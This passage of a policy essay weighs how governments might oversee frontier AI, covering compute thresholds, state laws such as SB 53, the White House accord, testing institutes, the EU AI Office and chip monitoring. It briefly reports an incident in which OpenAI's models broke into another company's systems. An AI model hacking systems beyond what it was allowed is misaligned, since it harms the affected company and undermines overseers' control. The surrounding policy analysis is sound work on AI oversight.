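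The sixfold figure is uncertain. *Mechanisms to Verify* uses an older estimate of threefold, while Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests the fall could be tenfold or more. Barnett cites a range of up to sixtyfold. That upper figure comes from *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, where a reader objected that it reflects how fast others catch up with inefficient models such as Grok 3, whose developers used enormous amounts of computing to make up for weaker methods. Others could therefore easily match those models with less.

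In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that the company had trained most of the Claude models released that year with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of those models had advanced the frontier. Outsiders had usually guessed that Anthropic used more computing. If researchers also overestimated the computing behind other recent models, efficiency has probably improved faster than they thought.

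California's frontier AI law, SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including any later reinforcement learning. A company that trains even one such model is a frontier developer, so the law covers Anthropic if its largest models exceed the threshold. But developers must publish a safety report only with each new frontier model, so a model below the threshold doesn't need one, however capable it is. New York largely copied California's definitions and has the same gap.

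The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a capability that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would fall below the European threshold in about 15 months. The European Commission can lower the threshold itself, and can also designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. In California, the Department of Technology recommends changes once a year, but they take effect only if the legislature passes them.

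Users of the forum LessWrong disagreed about what Kaplan's disclosure meant for plans like Barnett's. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure very bad news for agreements that rely on counting compute, because a secret project would need fewer chips than the designers of those agreements had assumed. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that it depended on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. He guessed that a model as good as Anthropic's Fable 5.0 would take about 10<sup>26</sup> operations even with the newest methods. If he is right, a compute threshold could still cover the most capable models for a while, but it would have to start lower than most people expected and fall every year.

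### Measuring something else

Legislators could avoid some of this trouble by regulating companies instead of models. SB 53 partly does this already, since its heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and better algorithms would not bring a company below that threshold. But a revenue test would miss a well-funded company that kept its best model for internal use and sold very little.

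OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model has learned to predict text by the end of the first stage of training. Companies would agree not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models' behaviour well enough. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in basing limits on it. Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could have very different abilities. A regulator would also need access to the company's internal results to check the figure.

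California State Senator Josh Becker introduced a bill on 7 December 2026 that would limit how companies use their computing power. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* reports that large developers would have to publish monthly, independently verifiable accounts of how they divide their computing power between reducing risk, research and serving customers. The bill would also cap the computing power used to build more capable systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports the bill but says he would not have endorsed one like it a year earlier, for fear that the state would implement it badly or too aggressively.

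Becker's cap on a company's share of computing for research has an advantage over a threshold for each model, because it applies however few operations each model takes. Kaplan still considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because companies need it for experiments as well as for the final training run. But the cap would not cover a small group that had learned the same methods, and the state's emergency services office, which would help to set the pace, has never done similar work.

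### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier AI, which focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). The laws require large developers to publish a framework describing how they will assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Phillips-Robins and Singer, in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (2026), consider the differences between the California and New York laws minor but meaningful. For example, California allows 15 days to report most incidents, while New York allows 72 hours.

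California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Illinois passed its law in July 2026. According to the accounting firm KPMG, the Illinois law goes further than the others by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year.

These laws do not require a company to get permission before it trains or sells a model, but they do change the legal status of its promises. In California, a developer that breaks its own safety framework now breaks the law, whereas before 2026 it risked only damage to its reputation. It can still rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change.

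The fines are small. California can impose up to $1 million for each violation, and New York up to $3 million for repeated violations. By one count, Anthropic's revenue had reached $47 billion a year in 2026. At that rate, it would take in $1 million and $3 million in about 11 and 34 minutes, respectively. A public finding that a company had lied about safety would probably hurt it more than either fine.

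California's law also failed to cover an early incident in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Most of the incidents the law lists involve death, injury or a materially higher risk of catastrophe, so a break-in that hurts nobody can go unreported. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, had proposed a broader one in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Wiener told Pho that settling for the narrower law had been a mistake.

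Employees could fill some of the gaps by reporting what they see. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments had narrowed the law's protection mainly to employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. An engineer on another team who noticed something alarming might not qualify.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends the basic design of SB 53. Legislators risk locking in rules that do not work if they act too early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. The law therefore lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices, and gives public bodies the means to check the companies' claims. The report treats the law as a way to gather evidence for better laws later.

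Checking is the weaker part. The report says that California needs more organisations able to evaluate models, fuller information about serious incidents, and a plan for AI that automates its own development. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem that a regulator can require transparency and still be unable to tell whether a system is transparent. Regulators need staff who can assess a safety framework, or the document will be of little use to them.

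Few people have that expertise, and companies compete to hire them. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one contributor has joined California's emergency services office, which receives the incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

### Promises in Washington

The federal government has mostly opposed the states' efforts, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes, and has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an accord at the White House with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk, whose AI company is part of SpaceX. Its formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

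The companies agreed to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to test them, and have a board committee review the results. NPR notes that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means a company could abandon it without breaking the law. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that he told reporters the companies would be "policing each other".

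An outside auditor is useful if it can see the evidence it needs and publish what it finds. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how far an auditor can get without legal power. Anthropic gave METR extensive access and let it publish its main conclusions about risk freely. But the company had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated concern about helping competitors is reasonable, but the public still has to take the conclusions largely on trust. A government inspector with a legal right to the same evidence could at least check the conclusions in private.

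Trump said that a committee of about ten people would watch over the accord. On 4 October he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). A president can create such a body quickly, but can give it only those powers over companies that Congress has granted. Putting an intelligence chief in charge may help the task force learn about foreign AI programmes, but it also makes the public less likely to learn what the task force finds.

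### Testing institutes and the EU AI Office

In 2023, Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test frontier models. The UK AI Security Institute, the larger of the two, had an annual budget of about £66 million and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. Congress allowed up to $10 million in 2024 to establish the American one, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British budget is about a thousandth of the $81 billion that Anthropic raised from investors in November 2026.

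Neither institute can make a company hand over a model. Both have tested models before release because companies agreed to it, and a company that disliked the results could decline next time. Engineers may speak more openly to a tester who cannot fine them. But the institutes cannot examine a company that refuses, which is when a government would most want to know what the company was doing.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has much stronger powers. It can demand documents and require access to a model to run its own evaluation. It can also tell a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. For a company with $47 billion in revenue, the maximum would be about $1.4 billion.

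The Commission could not use these powers against general-purpose models until August 2026, so there has been little time to see how it will use them. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they also handled many other parts of European AI policy. Its main duties concern models that companies put on the European market, so an American company that kept a model for its own researchers in California could stay largely out of the office's reach.

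| Body or law | What it can require | Access to models | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Safety frameworks, incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | No general right | Up to $1 million per violation, since January 2026 |
| New York | Similar documents and faster incident reports | No general right | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; none before January 2027 |
| Illinois | Similar documents and a yearly audit | Through auditors whom the company hires | State enforcement; audits have not yet begun |
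| White House accord | Nothing | Through auditors whom the company engages | None |
| US and UK testing institutes | Nothing | By agreement with the company | None |
| EU AI Office | Documents, evaluations, and changes to a model or its withdrawal | A legal right | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, since August 2026 |

The first element of Barnett's plan is a power to forbid companies to train a model, and none of these bodies has it. They also don't keep AI chips in monitored data centres or restrict research into better algorithms. The United States does control exports of advanced chips, so it has some idea where they go, and its incident channel with China could lead to more serious talks. Most of what governments have built so far would help them notice a danger, but they would need new laws to act on it.

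### A new agency, existing law or the companies

When the American government forced a company to withdraw models, it used a law meant for another purpose. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations.

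The episode is the best evidence for relying on existing law, because the government acted within days or weeks without waiting for Congress. But Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this approach "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than rules made by statute. Other companies could not learn from the outcome what they were allowed to release. A president who disliked a company could also use the same powers against it, as the dispute over military use of Claude suggests.

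Ramzanali and Lenhart compare such improvisation to "technical debt", the extra work programmers create for themselves later when they ship untidy code to meet a deadline. They want Congress to create an expert agency to enforce safety testing and transparency, promote competition and protect people's data. In their view, AI cannot be regulated separately from the search engines, cloud services and app stores through which people use it.

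Some AI executives prefer an industry-run body. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers supervise each other. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the proposal. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

FINRA, however, is a poor example of industry self-regulation. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that it enforces laws passed by Congress, and that a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves its rules. Even with that supervision, the advocacy group Better Markets doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately. A version for AI would have no federal AI law to enforce and no agency supervising it.

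A better argument for a voluntary approach is that the companies' engineers understand the newest models before anyone else does and can change a safety procedure in an afternoon. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord tried to balance regulation with the freedom that innovation needs, including innovation in safety. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith, given the recent hacks. Wheeler (2026) likewise argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that someone has to ensure that the companies' decisions serve the public.

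An agency is the more convincing remedy for the particular weaknesses of the current arrangements. It could employ its own experts for years, hold confidential evidence and compare companies with one another. It could also place inspectors permanently inside the companies, as Barnett recommends, following the model of nuclear regulation. Governments can't do any of this through occasional export orders or auditors hired by the companies.

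The broad agency that Ramzanali and Lenhart want would have to win fights with the country's largest companies over competition, privacy and AI at the same time. Congress took decades to give earlier regulators the powers they needed. A smaller agency responsible only for frontier AI safety would leave much of the "debt" they describe unaddressed, but Congress could create it sooner. The smaller agency could start with the staff of the existing testing institute and add a legal right of access, the power the institute most obviously lacks.

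### The price in liberty

Barnett's full regime would restrict people who have done nothing dangerous. Inspectors might regularly interview AI researchers about their work, and some scientists would have to give up lines of research. He suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and having them rent computing from large data centres instead. New chips would have to report their location to function. If developers learned to split training between many small sites, internet providers might have to look for suspicious traffic patterns.

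Restraining advanced AI would certainly impose burdens, but the catastrophe it is meant to prevent may never happen. A university that wanted its own chips for medical research would give something up now to reduce a risk that nobody can measure. Officials would also gain information and powers that a later government could abuse.

Barnett replies that governments would need most of the same infrastructure for milder aims. Even to slow AI development, or to make companies use certain safety techniques, a government would have to know who was training large models. It could therefore build the means to monitor chips without committing to a halt in AI development.

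This shows that the infrastructure would not be wasted, but it would be no less intrusive, because chips would report their location whether the government wanted a complete ban or a modest safety rule. Barnett also concedes that monitoring would be less useful to governments that rely on legal liability or on companies' own reports, as most American law on frontier AI now does. Someone who thinks those methods are sufficient has little reason to accept the monitoring.

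His case is stronger on timing. As long as training a dangerous model takes tens of thousands of chips, a government needs to watch only a handful of rich companies. If the same training later takes a hundred chips, the government would also have to watch universities, hospitals and small firms. A government that waits may therefore end up restricting far more people. Limits on research could slow the fall in the number of chips needed, but they would restrict scientists instead of chip owners.

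Engineering also affects how intrusive the monitoring becomes. Ideally, a device would confirm that a chip was not training a prohibited model and reveal nothing else about what its owner was using it for. Such devices exist only as prototypes and demonstrations, and they would have to withstand attacks by states. If governments did not trust the devices, Barnett expects they might demand to see everything that runs on the chips, or switch the chips off.
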